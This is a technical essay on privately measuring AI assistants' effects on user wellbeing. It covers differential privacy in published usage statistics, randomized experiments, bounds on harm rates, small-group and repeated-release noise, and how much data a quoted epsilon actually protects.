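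Hiding a category may also fail to protect it, because readers can sometimes work it out from the published categories. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. Adding noise to the published percentages would prevent readers from calculating the exact hidden figure.

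A lower minimum group size would reveal more harms, but also more about small groups of people. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially after testers at Imperial College linked one group to a popular open-source project, although this identified no one. Harms that affect a few dozen people will probably have to be found in other ways, such as through complaints or reports from doctors. An on-device assistant could help by showing its user a conversation that looks harmful and asking whether to send it to a human reviewer.

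### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI Signals, a public dataset about how people use ChatGPT, avoids the dangers of free text by using only fixed categories. Language models sort messages from OpenAI's logs into these categories, and OpenAI adds noise to the counts before publishing them as shares. This use of differential privacy protects the published figures, but OpenAI still holds the conversations.

According to the data dictionary that OpenAI published with version 1.0, the statistics come from 100,000 messages a month, sent by adults between July 2024 and December 2025. The privacy guarantee has ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages that users in the sample sent in the period. One message can affect up to 21 tables, and OpenAI scales the noise to cover its combined effect on all of them.

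OpenAI also takes credit for sampling. If an outsider doesn't know which messages are in the sample, the sampled data can use a larger ε′ while the guarantee for all messages stays at ε. With a share s of messages sampled,

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s).

If OpenAI sampled one message in 1,000, for example, enough noise to give ε′ = 8.8 within the sample would give ε = 2 overall.

The guarantee is weaker than an ε of 2 suggests, because it applies to each message separately. Someone who sent 300 messages in a month would have a total ε of 600 under basic composition, although few of those messages would probably be sampled. A δ of 1/N would also permit a procedure that exposes one message on average, but OpenAI's Gaussian noise doesn't fail that way.

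Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories give an attacker much less to exploit than written descriptions do. But fixed categories also make harms harder to discover. Version 1.0 has seven broad topics, and one of them, "Self-expression", combines greetings, role-playing games and conversations about relationships. If ChatGPT began to damage some users' marriages, the evidence would be in the same category as greetings. The release described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) is more detailed, with 165 categories in nearly 100 countries, but the categories are all work activities.

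## From levels to effects: experiments with private outcomes

Suppose one million of the 10 million users talk to the assistant heavily at night. Of these, 0.60% are in distress, compared with 0.10% of everyone else, so the overall rate is still 0.15%. Distress is six times as common among the heavy users, but the assistant may not be the cause, because people in distress may seek it out when they can't sleep. If 0.80% of the heavy users would have been in distress without the assistant, it has prevented 2,000 cases. If only 0.10% would have been, it has caused 5,000. Counting the cases more accurately can't show which is true, because the count would be the same either way.

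### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the missing information in terms of potential outcomes. Suppose the assistant's maker has an old version and a new one. For each user, let Y(0) be 1 if the user would be in distress with the old version and 0 otherwise, and let Y(1) be the same for the new version. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

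No one can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same time. But if a coin toss decides which version each user gets, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The difference between their rates of distress is then an unbiased estimate of τ.

Comparing the assistant with no assistant is harder, because the assistant is what records users' distress. The maker could give some people software that measures distress but doesn't converse, but few people may want it. Most private experiments would therefore compare versions of the assistant.

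### Experiments under local DP

Ohnishi and Awan studied how to estimate τ when each device adds its own noise. In the obvious method, the device applies randomized response to the version it has and separately adds Laplace noise to the outcome. Some users then appear in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. If half the users have each version and the two reports share ε = 1 equally, 38% of devices report the wrong version, and the measured effect is on average about a quarter of the true one. The analyst can correct for this by multiplying the measured effect by about four, but that also multiplies the noise by about four.

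The mean squared error of this method with N users is of order 1/(Nε⁴) when ε is small. The noise in the outcomes contributes one factor of 1/ε², and the correction for wrong versions contributes another. Halving ε therefore requires 16 times as many users for the same accuracy.

A better method combines the two facts into one number before adding noise. If the probability of getting the new version is p, the device calculates

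A = Y/p with the new version, or A = −Y/(1 − p) with the old one.

When p is one half, A is 2Y or −2Y. The average of A over all users is an unbiased estimate of τ, so the server never needs data on who had which version. The error falls to order 1/(Nε²), and halving ε requires only four times as many users. Ohnishi and Awan prove that for ε up to 1, no local method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

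In the paper's simulations with 10,000 users, ε = 1 and outcomes between 0 and 1, the 95% confidence interval was 0.915 wide with separate noise and 0.117 wide with the combined number. This somewhat overstates the combined number's advantage, because its noise is scaled to a largest change of 2. That is enough to hide the outcome, but changing both the version and the outcome could move A from −2 to 2, a change of 4. Hiding both at ε = 1 would require twice as much noise and widen the interval to about 0.22, which is still much narrower than with separate noise.

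They also reanalysed a trial in Colombia that randomly assigned 5,240 schoolchildren to a programme that paid for good attendance or to a control group. Without noise, the interval for the estimated effect on attendance was −4 to 5 percentage points. At ε = 1, it was −12 to 13 points with the combined number and −90 to 56 points with separate noise. However, the combined number answers only one question, whereas an analyst can reuse separate reports to answer others.

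If the server assigns the versions at random, the version reveals nothing about the user, and the device needs to protect only the outcome. The calculations for the running example below assume this kind of assignment.

### Experiments with secure totals

Comparing two averages requires only totals, so experiments suit secure aggregation. In the design by Chen and colleagues, each device sends noisy versions of its outcome X and of X², and the server obtains the sum of both for each group. The sums of X give the two averages, whose difference estimates the effect. The sums of X² show how much the outcomes vary, which the analyst needs to calculate a confidence interval. For a yes/no outcome, X² equals X, so one total per group is enough.

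The device adds noise by tossing a virtual coin. It converts its outcome to a probability between a quarter and three quarters, tosses a coin with that probability of heads a few hundred times, and reports the number of heads. Chen and colleagues allocate 99% of the privacy budget to X and 1% to X², because an error in the variance affects the interval much less than an error in the average. Each user is in only one group, so the two groups don't have to share the budget.

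The width of the resulting interval is roughly proportional to

√(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁ + (c²/ε²)(1/n₀² + 1/n₁²)),

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups, s₀² and s₁² are the variances of their outcomes, and c depends on the range of the outcomes and on δ. The first two terms are sampling error and the last is privacy noise. Making both groups ten times larger cuts the sampling variance to a tenth and the noise variance to a hundredth. If a company tries a new feature on a very small group, however, the noise in that group's total can dominate.

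The table shows the average width of 90% confidence intervals in their simulations at ε = 1, for outcomes on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Simulation | No noise | Central DP | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes vary little, 1,000 users per group | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| Outcomes vary more, 1,000 users per group | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Outcomes vary more, 10,000 users per group | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

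The private intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time, as intended. In the first row, the noise made the interval about 40 times wider because people's outcomes were so similar that there was hardly any sampling error. In the last row, the noise barely changed the interval's width. Replacing a trusted party with secure aggregation reduced accuracy very little in any of the three rows.

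### How many users an experiment needs

Suppose the new version cuts distress from 0.15% to 0.12%. The analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the change (the power of the experiment) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. The number of users needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₀ + v₁) / d²,

where d is the difference to be detected, here 0.0003, and v₀ and v₁ are the variances of one user's report under each version. Without noise, v is p(1 − p) for a prevalence p, which gives n ≈ 235,000. Under local DP at ε = 1, randomized response adds about 0.92 to each variance, which is more than 600 times the variance that was there before, and n rises to about 160 million.

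Distributed DP adds noise to each group's total. With 238,000 users per version, the expected number of people in distress is 357 with the old version and 286 with the new one. The difference of 71 typically varies by about 25 through chance. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.9 people in each total adds little to this variation, so about 3,000 extra users per version are enough to compensate.

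The table compares the privacy models at ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁹ for shuffling. The last column repeats the calculation for a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Model | Users per version, perfect detector | Users per version, realistic detector |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 235,000 | 3.1 million |
| Central DP | 237,000 | 3.1 million |
| Distributed DP, allowing for half the noise to be missing | 238,000 | 3.1 million |
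| Shuffle model | 430,000 | 3.1 million |
| Local DP | 160 million | 260 million |

An operator with 10 million users could run the experiment under every model except local DP. If it split all its users between the two versions under local DP, it would have only about a 70% chance of detecting that a new version eliminated distress, even with a perfect detector. Adding noise separately to version and outcome would be even worse. By Ohnishi and Awan's formula, detecting the fall to 0.12% would then take about 47 billion users in total.

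The realistic detector requires 13 times as many users because false alarms add random variation to both groups. But the experiment removes the detector's worst problem, that a small misjudgement of its specificity can double the estimated prevalence. False alarms occur at nearly the same rate in both groups, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts one group's rate from the other's. The share of users flagged falls by 0.0237 percentage points, and dividing by the same correction factor as before, 0.79, gives the true fall of 0.03 percentage points. If the true specificity were 98.9%, the answer would still be 0.03.

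This works only if the detector makes mistakes equally often with both versions. That isn't guaranteed, because the assistant is both the treatment and part of the measuring instrument. A new version that discouraged people from talking about their feelings might produce fewer false alarms. If the detector's specificity were 99.024% with the new version instead of 99%, flags would fall as much as in the example even if distress didn't change. Asking a sample of users in both groups to complete the same questionnaire outside the conversation would help to detect this.

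Users who stop reporting can also bias the comparison. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but if one version drives distressed people away, the users who remain are no longer comparable. The operator knows how many users it assigned to each version, so it can at least check whether more devices have stopped reporting in one group.

### Effects without random assignment

Some causes of distress, such as using an assistant for hours every night, are difficult or wrong to assign at random, so the analyst has to compare people who chose differently. *Differentially Private Average Treatment Effect Estimation by Propensity Score Blocking* (Stewardson, White and Groce, 2026) gives the example of a medicine that might appear harmful because doctors prescribe it more often to people with worse hearts.

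An estimate from such data depends on two further assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice is unrelated to their potential outcomes. The second is overlap, which means that for every set of those characteristics, some people choose one option and some choose the other. If everyone with insomnia used the assistant at night, there would be no nonusers with insomnia to compare them with.

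Under these assumptions, the analyst can compare people with the same propensity score, the probability that someone with their characteristics makes the choice in question, instead of matching people on every characteristic. Stewardson and colleagues estimate the scores privately and sort people into blocks with similar scores. Within each block, they add noise to the number of people and the sum of outcomes, separately for those who made the choice and those who didn't. They then average the differences between the two groups across blocks. They say five blocks remove about 90% of the bias from recorded characteristics. In simulations at ε = 1, their method had on average 75% less error than a method from 2019.

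Small datasets remain a problem. On a 2,675-person dataset from a US job training programme, the typical error at ε = 1 was about $1,750, while the estimated effect on earnings was about $2,240. The method also gives no confidence intervals. Guha and Reiter (2024), in *Differentially Private Estimation of Weighted Average Treatment Effects for Binary Outcomes*, provide them for yes/no outcomes by splitting the records into separate sets, estimating the effect in each, and adding noise to the average.

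*PrivATE* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches individuals instead. For each person who made one choice, its software finds several people with similar scores who made the other. It uses their average outcome to estimate the outcome that person would have had after making the other choice. Someone with unusual characteristics might be matched to hundreds of others and strongly influence the result, so the software limits how often it can use each person. A low limit reduces the noise but forces worse matches, and the software sets the limit according to ε and the data. On a dataset of 445 people, it came within 20% of the non-private estimate at ε = 3, while most rival methods were off by more than 100%.

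That comparison covers only the error due to privacy. If the non-private estimate was wrong because of something nobody recorded, a private method that reproduced it exactly would be wrong too. PrivATE also requires a trusted party to hold all the records, though a welfare study might use sealed hardware instead. Blocking could work with secure aggregation, because once a scoring formula exists, each device can work out its own block and contribute to that block's totals.

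The characteristics used in such studies should describe people before the assistant could have changed them. An on-device assistant's user model records far more characteristics than a typical survey, but it begins only when the person starts using the assistant. Loneliness recorded in the third month, for example, could be a reason for heavy use or a result of it.

### What an average effect can hide

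Even a perfect experiment can't determine how many people the assistant harmed. Suppose that 10% of people would be badly off without the assistant and 8% with it. The average effect is good, but the assistant might have helped 2% of people and harmed no one, or it might have helped everyone in the 10% and made a different 8% badly off.

Let h be the share of people harmed, meaning those who are badly off with the assistant but would have been well without it. Given h, the two known percentages determine every other entry in the table.

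| | Well with the assistant | Badly off with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well without it | 90% − h | h | 90% |
| Badly off without it | 2% + h | 8% − h | 10% |
| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

No share can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 8%, and the share helped, 2% + h, can be anything from 2% to 10%. More generally, if b₀ is the share badly off without the assistant and b₁ the share badly off with it,

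max(0, b₁ − b₀) ≤ h ≤ min(b₁, 1 − b₀).

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data. A larger sample can't narrow them, because an experiment shows each person either with or without the assistant, never both. In the running example, moving all 10 million users to the new version might spare 3,000 people from distress and harm no one, or it might spare 15,000 and put 12,000 others in distress.

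Data about subgroups can narrow the range. Kallus applies the bounds within each subgroup and then averages them. In the table below, the overall figures are still 10% and 8%, and the groups are based on characteristics recorded before the experiment.

| Group | Share of everyone | Badly off without | Badly off with | Share of the group harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in serious difficulty | 5% | 95% | 86% | 0 to 5% |
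| Poor sleepers | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% to 20% |
| Everyone else | 85% | 5% | 2% | 0 to 2% |

Weighting the groups by size puts the share of everyone harmed between 1% and about 4%, instead of between 0 and 8%. The poor sleepers raise the lower limit because they do worse on average with the assistant than without it. The people already in difficulty reduce the upper limit because hardly any of them would have been well without the assistant, so hardly any can have been harmed.

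Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, show that finer subgroups never widen the bounds, and that four groups are enough to make them as narrow as the recorded characteristics allow. The analyst sorts people by which of four outcomes is easiest to predict for them: being well without the assistant, badly off without it, well with it, or badly off with it. A device could apply a published sorting rule to its own user, and the server would need only eight totals, one for each group in each arm of the experiment, with noise added to each. The rule has to come from other data, or from a separate part of the same data, and less accurate predictions give wider bounds.

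Stronger assumptions can reduce the range to a single number, but no experiment can test them. If the assistant never harms anyone, h is 0. If a person's outcome with the assistant is unrelated to their outcome without it, h is 90% × 8% = 7.2%. The same data give very different answers under the two assumptions, which is a good reason to publish the range.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as harm. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) distinguishes two definitions. On the interventionist definition, a treatment is harmful if some group with a known characteristic does worse with it on average, as the poor sleepers do. On the counterfactual definition, it is harmful if it makes anyone worse off, even if those people can't be identified. A company can act on the first kind of harm by changing what the assistant does for poor sleepers. The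 second kind may matter just as much morally, but the data can only put bounds on how common it is. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) derives bounds that separate direct from indirect harm. In a welfare study, these might help distinguish harm caused by the assistant's advice from harm caused by lost sleep.

### Switching versions within one person

Researchers can also learn about individual effects by giving the same person both versions, switching between them at random. This is called an N-of-1 trial, and a phone could run one automatically. The daily records would stay on the phone, which would report only its estimate of the effect on its user, with added noise or through secure aggregation.

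The method needs a measure that changes often. Suppose a user is badly off in 10% of weeks with one version and 20% with the other, and that each week is independent. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take almost 200 weeks with each version, or nearly eight years in total. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in a daily measure, such as hours of sleep, would take about 63 days with each version.

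It also requires that the effects of one version wear off before the next period begins, and that nothing else is changing steadily over time. *The possibilities of the use of N-of-1 and do-it-yourself trials* lists ageing and adaptation to the treatment among the possible sources of such a trend. Effects that last into the next period are called carryover. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) defines carryover by comparing a person's outcomes in the same period under two sequences of treatments that differ only in an earlier period. Many trials leave a gap between treatments to reduce carryover, as *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) notes. A gap may not help much with an assistant, because changing the software will not by itself correct a false belief the user has adopted or put them back in touch with a friend.

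Carryover also increased the rate of false positives in the simulations in *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials*, especially in N-of-1 trials. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* suggests including earlier treatments in the statistical model, but warns that carryover is hard to estimate for one person who has switched only a few times. Pooling results from many people can reveal the average carryover, though not each person's.

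Even without carryover, estimates of individual effects vary more than the true effects do. If two versions had identical effects and each of 10 million devices tested for a difference at the 5% level, about 250,000 would wrongly report that the new version had harmed their user. The analyst has to subtract this expected number from the reported count before claiming that anyone was harmed.

### Effects on people who are not users

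All these methods assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which version of the assistant other people have. Assistants can easily violate this. A message that an assistant drafts can start or end an argument with its recipient, and a user who talks to an assistant every evening may be neglecting a partner.

Spillovers between users distort the comparison. Suppose every user lives with one other user, and the new version cuts the risk of distress by 0.03 percentage points for its own user and by 0.01 points for the other person. Giving it to everyone would cut each person's risk by 0.04 points. But if a separate coin toss decides each person's version, about half the people in each group live with someone who has the new version, so both groups get the same average spillover benefit and the experiment finds a difference of only 0.03 points. Assigning whole households to the same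 version would reveal the full effect, but it provides fewer independent comparisons. *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison* (2025) shows how a crossover trial within families can represent relatives' influence on each other, provided that this influence doesn't carry over in certain ways from one period to the next.

No participating device records what happens to people who don't use the assistant. Suppose each of the 10 million users is close to three such people, and the new version raises their risk of distress by 0.01 percentage points. That would put 3,000 more people in distress, offsetting the drop of 3,000 among users, but the experiment would still look like a clear success.

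The operator could introduce the new version in randomly chosen towns and compare them with other towns, using hospital records or surveys that cover all residents. This would require many towns, because the effect on a whole town would be small. A user's device could also look for signs of trouble in messages from friends and family, but those people never agreed to take part, and the privacy guarantee would not fully cover them. If a friend appeared in the data of five users, each protected at ε = 1, the friend's guarantee could be as weak as ε = 5.

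### Withholding a safer version

If the new version is safer, an experiment leaves some people with the worse one. In the distributed design, 238,000 users would keep the old version, and about 71 more of them would be in distress that week than if they had switched. Under local DP, the experiment would need about 160 million people on the old version, and about 48,000 more of them would be in distress. Noisier reports are therefore an ethical problem as well as a statistical one, because more people have to go without the better version before anyone can be confident that it is better.

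The usual justification for a medical trial is that no one yet knows which treatment is better. The same is true of many software updates, and the new version may turn out to be the harmful one. This justification fails if the maker already has good evidence that a change prevents serious harm, such as a fix that stops the assistant from encouraging self-harm. The maker should then give the fix to everyone and compare distress before and after, although this measures the effect less precisely. If a change has to reach users gradually for technical reasons, randomizing the order allows a fair comparison without delaying anyone's update for the study.

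Companies often test software without asking users about each test. But an experiment that measures distress as an outcome resembles a medical trial, and it needs participants' consent even if their reports are protected. Differential privacy limits what others can learn about participants, but it doesn't protect them from harm that the version being tested may cause.

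## Small groups, extreme outcomes and repeated measurement

Central DP can easily produce a single national count at ε = 1. To study how harms and benefits are distributed, researchers also need figures for small groups, for the people with the most extreme outcomes, and for the same population week after week.

### Small groups

Suppose the analyst divides the 10 million users into 100 regions of 100,000 users each, with about 150 people in distress in each region. Each user belongs to only one region, so their data can affect only one count, and a single ε of 1 covers all 100 counts. The table shows the typical error in the number of people in distress, assuming a perfect detector.

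| Users in the group | Expected in distress | Sampling error | Noise, central DP | Noise, local DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 15,000 | 122 | 1.4 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 150 | 12 | 1.4 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 30 |

Under local DP, the standard error for a region is 0.30 percentage points, twice the prevalence, so the analyst could not reliably tell a region with no distress from one with three times the national rate. Central DP adds only about 0.0014 points of noise.

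Some groups are too small to measure even with central DP, mostly because of sampling error rather than the privacy noise. For the standard error to be a fifth of the prevalence, a group needs about 16,700 users without the noise and 17,900 with it. The noise exceeds the sampling error only in groups of fewer than about 1,300 users, where the analyst would expect at most two cases. With a detector that has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a group needs about 200,000 users for the same precision, so even the 100 regions would be too small.

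Groups shrink quickly when analysts combine characteristics. Fifty regions, six age bands, ten languages and two sexes make 6,000 cells, with an average of about 1,700 users and 2.5 cases. At ε = 1, the noise would add at least five false cases to about 20 of the cells, enough to make distress look three times as common as it is in an average cell. Even without the noise, chance would produce about 25 cells that extreme. Many of these accidents would appear at the top of a ranking of the cells. Replacing negative counts with zero would reduce only the downward errors, so the cells would add up to about 600 cases too many.

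The same amount of noise is a larger share of a small count, so it distorts figures about minorities most. Lin and Slavković warn in *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice* that, as a general principle, a protected release can preserve national patterns while weakening estimates for small areas, subpopulations and rare outcomes. Alexis Santos-Lozada, Jeffrey Howard and Ashton Verdery measured this effect in 2020 by recalculating US county death rates with a test version of the Census Bureau's differentially private population counts. The rates changed most for racial and ethnic minorities and in less urban areas.

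In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found a similar pattern in AI models, where training with DP reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. In a model that classified faces by gender, for example, DP widened the gap in accuracy between white and Black faces. A distress detector trained with DP might therefore make more mistakes about minorities even before anyone adds noise to a count.

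Noise in a count is easier to allow for than an unknown bias, because the operator can publish how much noise it added. In a cell with 1.5 expected cases, the analyst should account for the noise by using a standard error of 1.9 people instead of 1.2. Lin and Slavković give an example where ignoring the noise produced confidence intervals that missed the true value too often. The usual alternative to adding noise is to withhold counts for small groups, which leaves a minority with no figure.

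### Extreme outcomes

Some of the worst harms may fall on the heaviest users. A low cap on each person's contribution hides how heavy their use is, but raising the cap adds noise. When devices report time separately for several subjects, the system that Cheu and colleagues describe also limits either the number of subjects one user can contribute to or the user's total across all subjects.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, 80% spend 12 minutes a day with the assistant, 15% spend one hour, 4% spend four hours and 1% spend twelve hours. The true average is 35.4 minutes. The table shows the typical error in the published average at ε = 1, including bias, sampling error and noise.

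| Cap per user | Average after capping | Typical error, central DP | Typical error, local DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| 4 hours | 30.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| 12 hours | 35.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| 24 hours | 35.4 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |

Under central DP, the operator can set the cap at 24 hours and lose almost no accuracy. Under local DP, the four-hour cap gives the most accurate average, but it can be bad for detecting harm because someone who spends twelve hours a day with the assistant looks the same in the data as someone who spends four.

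Counting people instead of hours avoids the problem. The number of users who spend more than eight hours a day has a sensitivity of 1, since each person adds at most one to it, whether they spend nine hours or twenty. In the example the count is 100, and central DP would add noise of about 1.4.

The system finds quantiles from counts of this kind. To find the 90th percentile, it counts the users who spend at most 10 minutes, then at most 20, and so on until the count passes 9,000, here at one hour. Google's sealed hardware uses this method, called AboveThreshold, to tune caps. A single ε covers the whole search because the method reveals only whether each noisy count has reached a noisy target, and stops at the first one that has.

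The general version of AboveThreshold adds noise with a scale of 4/ε to each count. Bell-Clark and colleagues prove that a scale of 2/ε is enough for quantiles, because changing one person's data can't raise some counts and lower others. At ε = 1, the search would usually end within about ten places of the right user in a ranking of all 10,000.

A quantile doesn't show how heavy use is among the people above it. If the heaviest 1% of users went from 12 hours to 16, the 90th percentile would stay at one hour, but the 99.5th would rise from 12 hours to 16. An analyst looking for harm should therefore publish several high quantiles. In a group of 10,000, the 99.5th percentile depends on roughly the 50th-heaviest user, so it can be estimated despite the noise. The 99.95th depends on the fifth-heaviest, so an error of ten places in the ranking would make it meaningless.

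### A new figure every week

When 52 weekly reports share a yearly ε of 1 under basic composition, central DP adds noise of about 74 people to each distress count. Under local DP, the standard error rises to about 1.6 percentage points, or 164,000 people, eleven times the number in distress.

With local DP, it would be better for each device to report only once a year, in a randomly chosen week, and to use the whole ε of 1 on that report. About 192,000 devices would report each week, and the error would fall to 0.22 points. The error would still be larger than the prevalence, and the analyst could no longer follow the same person over time. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, calls it currently impractical to protect a whole user with local DP in federated learning across devices.

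Tighter composition helps central DP more. Basic composition adds up the worst case for every week, although the worst case is very unlikely to happen every time. Zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) accounts for this by measuring privacy loss on a different scale, ρ. Sedimo and colleagues give the formulas. For a count with a sensitivity of 1, Gaussian noise with variance

σ² = 1/(2ρ)

satisfies ρ-zCDP. The ρ values of separate releases add up, and the total converts to

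ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For a yearly ε of 1 with δ = 10⁻⁹, the total ρ can be about 0.0118. The table shows the resulting noise in each figure, as a number of people.

| Figures published per year | Laplace noise, basic composition | Gaussian noise, zCDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 17 | 23 |
| 52 | 74 | 47 |
| 365 | 516 | 124 |

The noise grows with the square root of the number of releases instead of the number itself, but the operator has to accept a δ above zero, and the method is worse for short series. For 52 weekly reports under local DP, it only reduces the error from 1.6 points to 1.5.

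Weekly reporting on small groups is hard even for central DP. If 150 people in a region are in distress, noise of 47 people is almost a third of the count and about four times the sampling error. The number in distress would have to nearly double from one week to the next before the analyst could distinguish the change from chance. Publishing regional figures once a quarter would cut the noise to about 6 people.

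### Stored answers

A device can also avoid using up its budget by randomising its answer once, storing the result and sending it again each week. Google's RAPPOR used this method, called memoization. Sending the same noisy answer 52 times reveals no more than sending it once. If the device instead added fresh noise at ε = 1 every week, an observer could average the 52 reports and learn the true answer of a user whose state never changed.

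Stored noisy answers can reveal when a user's state changes. Suppose each device stores two, one to send when its user is in distress and one to send otherwise. At ε = 1, the two answers differ on about 61% of devices, and those devices' reports would flip in the week their user's state changed. Reports would never flip otherwise, so a flip proves that the state changed, and no finite ε bounds the privacy loss over the whole series of reports. RAPPOR obscured such flips by adding a second layer of fresh noise to each report, which somewhat reduced accuracy.

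With memoization, the same devices send false answers every week, so the estimated level could be wrong by 3,000 people all year, and averaging the weeks wouldn't help. But these errors cancel when the analyst compares two weeks. If 5,000 people entered distress and another 5,000 recovered, the estimated change would have a standard error of about 140 people, compared with 4,300 if each device used fresh noise. The changes in devices' answers that make this comparison more precise also expose individuals.

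An operator can store noisy totals as well. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Ted describes a LinkedIn system that tells marketers about the users who engage with their content. A marketer who repeats a query on the same day gets the same noisy answer, so they can't average the noise away.

### Spending the budget only on changes

If distress is usually stable, the analyst learns little from most weekly figures. The operator could instead publish one count and then use AboveThreshold to check each week whether the true count had moved by more than, say, 750 people. All the weeks in which the answer was no would share one ε. After a yes, the operator would publish a new count and start checking again.

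A yearly ε of 1 could cover four published counts at ε = 0.125 each and three monitoring periods at about 0.17 each. The noise in a published count would be about 11 people instead of 74. The noise in each weekly check would be about 38 people, so neither noise nor sampling error would often cause a false alarm.

However, smaller changes stay hidden. The number of people in distress could rise by 700, nearly 5%, and stay there all year without triggering a new figure. The system would also have no budget left after the third change, so it would stop producing new figures in an unstable year, when they might matter most.

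In 2018 Matthew Joseph, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Bo Waggoner published a version for local DP, in which devices vote on whether the last estimate is still accurate. The privacy loss depends on how often the population changes, not on how many weeks pass. But each new estimate still has the large error of local DP, so this method wouldn't reveal a rare harm.

### The privacy unit behind a quoted ε

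Published values of ε often cover very different amounts of data. The table uses values that Ted collected, and its last column adds them up over a year under basic composition, for a user who contributes as much as the system allows.

| System | Quoted ε | Privacy unit | Total ε over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, types of health data people use | 2 | One user's day | 730 |
| Microsoft, time spent in Windows apps | 1.672 | One user's six hours | 2,441 |
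| Wikimedia, page views since 2023 | 0.72 | One user's day | 263 |
| LinkedIn, engagement with content | 34.9 | One user's month, for each analyst | 419 |

Microsoft's ε looks stronger than Apple's but covers a quarter as much time. LinkedIn's ε applies to each analyst separately, so two analysts who pooled their results could double it.

Ted uses two imaginary systems to show that which one is better depends on the period considered, even after multiplying by the number of days. The first has ε = 0.2 for each user's day and the second has ε = 3 for each user's month. The first protects any single day better, but its total over 30 days is 6, so the second protects the month better. For a welfare study, a month or a year is usually the more relevant period, because an episode of depression lasts longer than a day.

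The word "user" can also mean a device, an account or a household. Someone who used the same assistant on a phone and a laptop, each protected at ε = 1, could have a total ε of 2. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that protecting one individual may be too weak if a whole household shares a voice assistant. It also describes a dataset about shared links in which Facebook protected single actions, such as one person viewing one post, because protecting whole users would have required much more noise.

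According to Ted, Facebook's guarantee across all types of action amounted to an ε of 1.69 for 96.6% of users. The rest, who were the most active, had weaker protection. A welfare study that protected each conversation separately would likewise give the least protection to its heaviest users, who may have the most sensitive data.

Google's 2025 system protects each upload separately, so if a phone uploaded once a day at ε = 1, its user's total ε could reach 7 after a week and 365 after a year. To protect a user's whole week at ε = 1, the analyst has to limit each phone to one upload a week. This can be impossible if the phone has to delete its records after two days.

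Cheu and colleagues planned to remove this restriction by assembling the units on the server. Each upload would contain the time of each event and an identifier for its user, inside the encrypted data. The sealed hardware would group the data by identifier and week, and apply one contribution bound to each group. The access policy would state the unit, so outsiders could check it.

Google has not announced that it has finished this work. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon (2026) still describes the guarantee as "user-level ε=1", and her plans for the system are faster hardware and richer analysis. The training system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 tracks how often each device takes part, which is the kind of record a yearly guarantee needs. But they present it as a way to train models, not as the planned upgrade for weekly statistics.

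### Choosing ε

The main official guidance is NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226* explains that the guidelines arrange the parts of a privacy claim in a pyramid, with ε and δ at the top and the privacy unit, trust model, security and data collection among the layers beneath. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a small ε gives little protection if the privacy unit is a single upload or an attacker can read the raw data.

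An operator could therefore choose the unit first, then the largest acceptable rise in an observer's odds, and then the number of figures to publish. For example, if a year of weekly reports may at most double those odds, the yearly ε is about 0.69. Under basic composition, the central noise in each weekly count would be about 106 people. That is less than the sampling error of the national figure, so the operator could publish the national figure every week. In a region with 150 people in distress, the same noise would make a weekly figure almost useless, so the operator would have to publish regional figures less often, merge regions or accept a larger ε.

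## Reconstructing one person's data from reports and totals

Suppose a company gives its staff an on-device assistant, and a manager can ask the operator for exact counts. The manager asks how many employees showed signs of serious distress last week, and the answer is 14. The manager then asks the same question about employees who joined before June, and the answer is 13. If only one person has joined since, the manager can tell that this person was one of the 14. Security researchers call this a differencing attack.

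A minimum group size wouldn't stop someone from working out one person's data by subtracting one count from another, because both counts could cover thousands of people. The operator could compare each question with all the earlier ones and refuse dangerous pairs, but two people could ask one question each and combine their answers.

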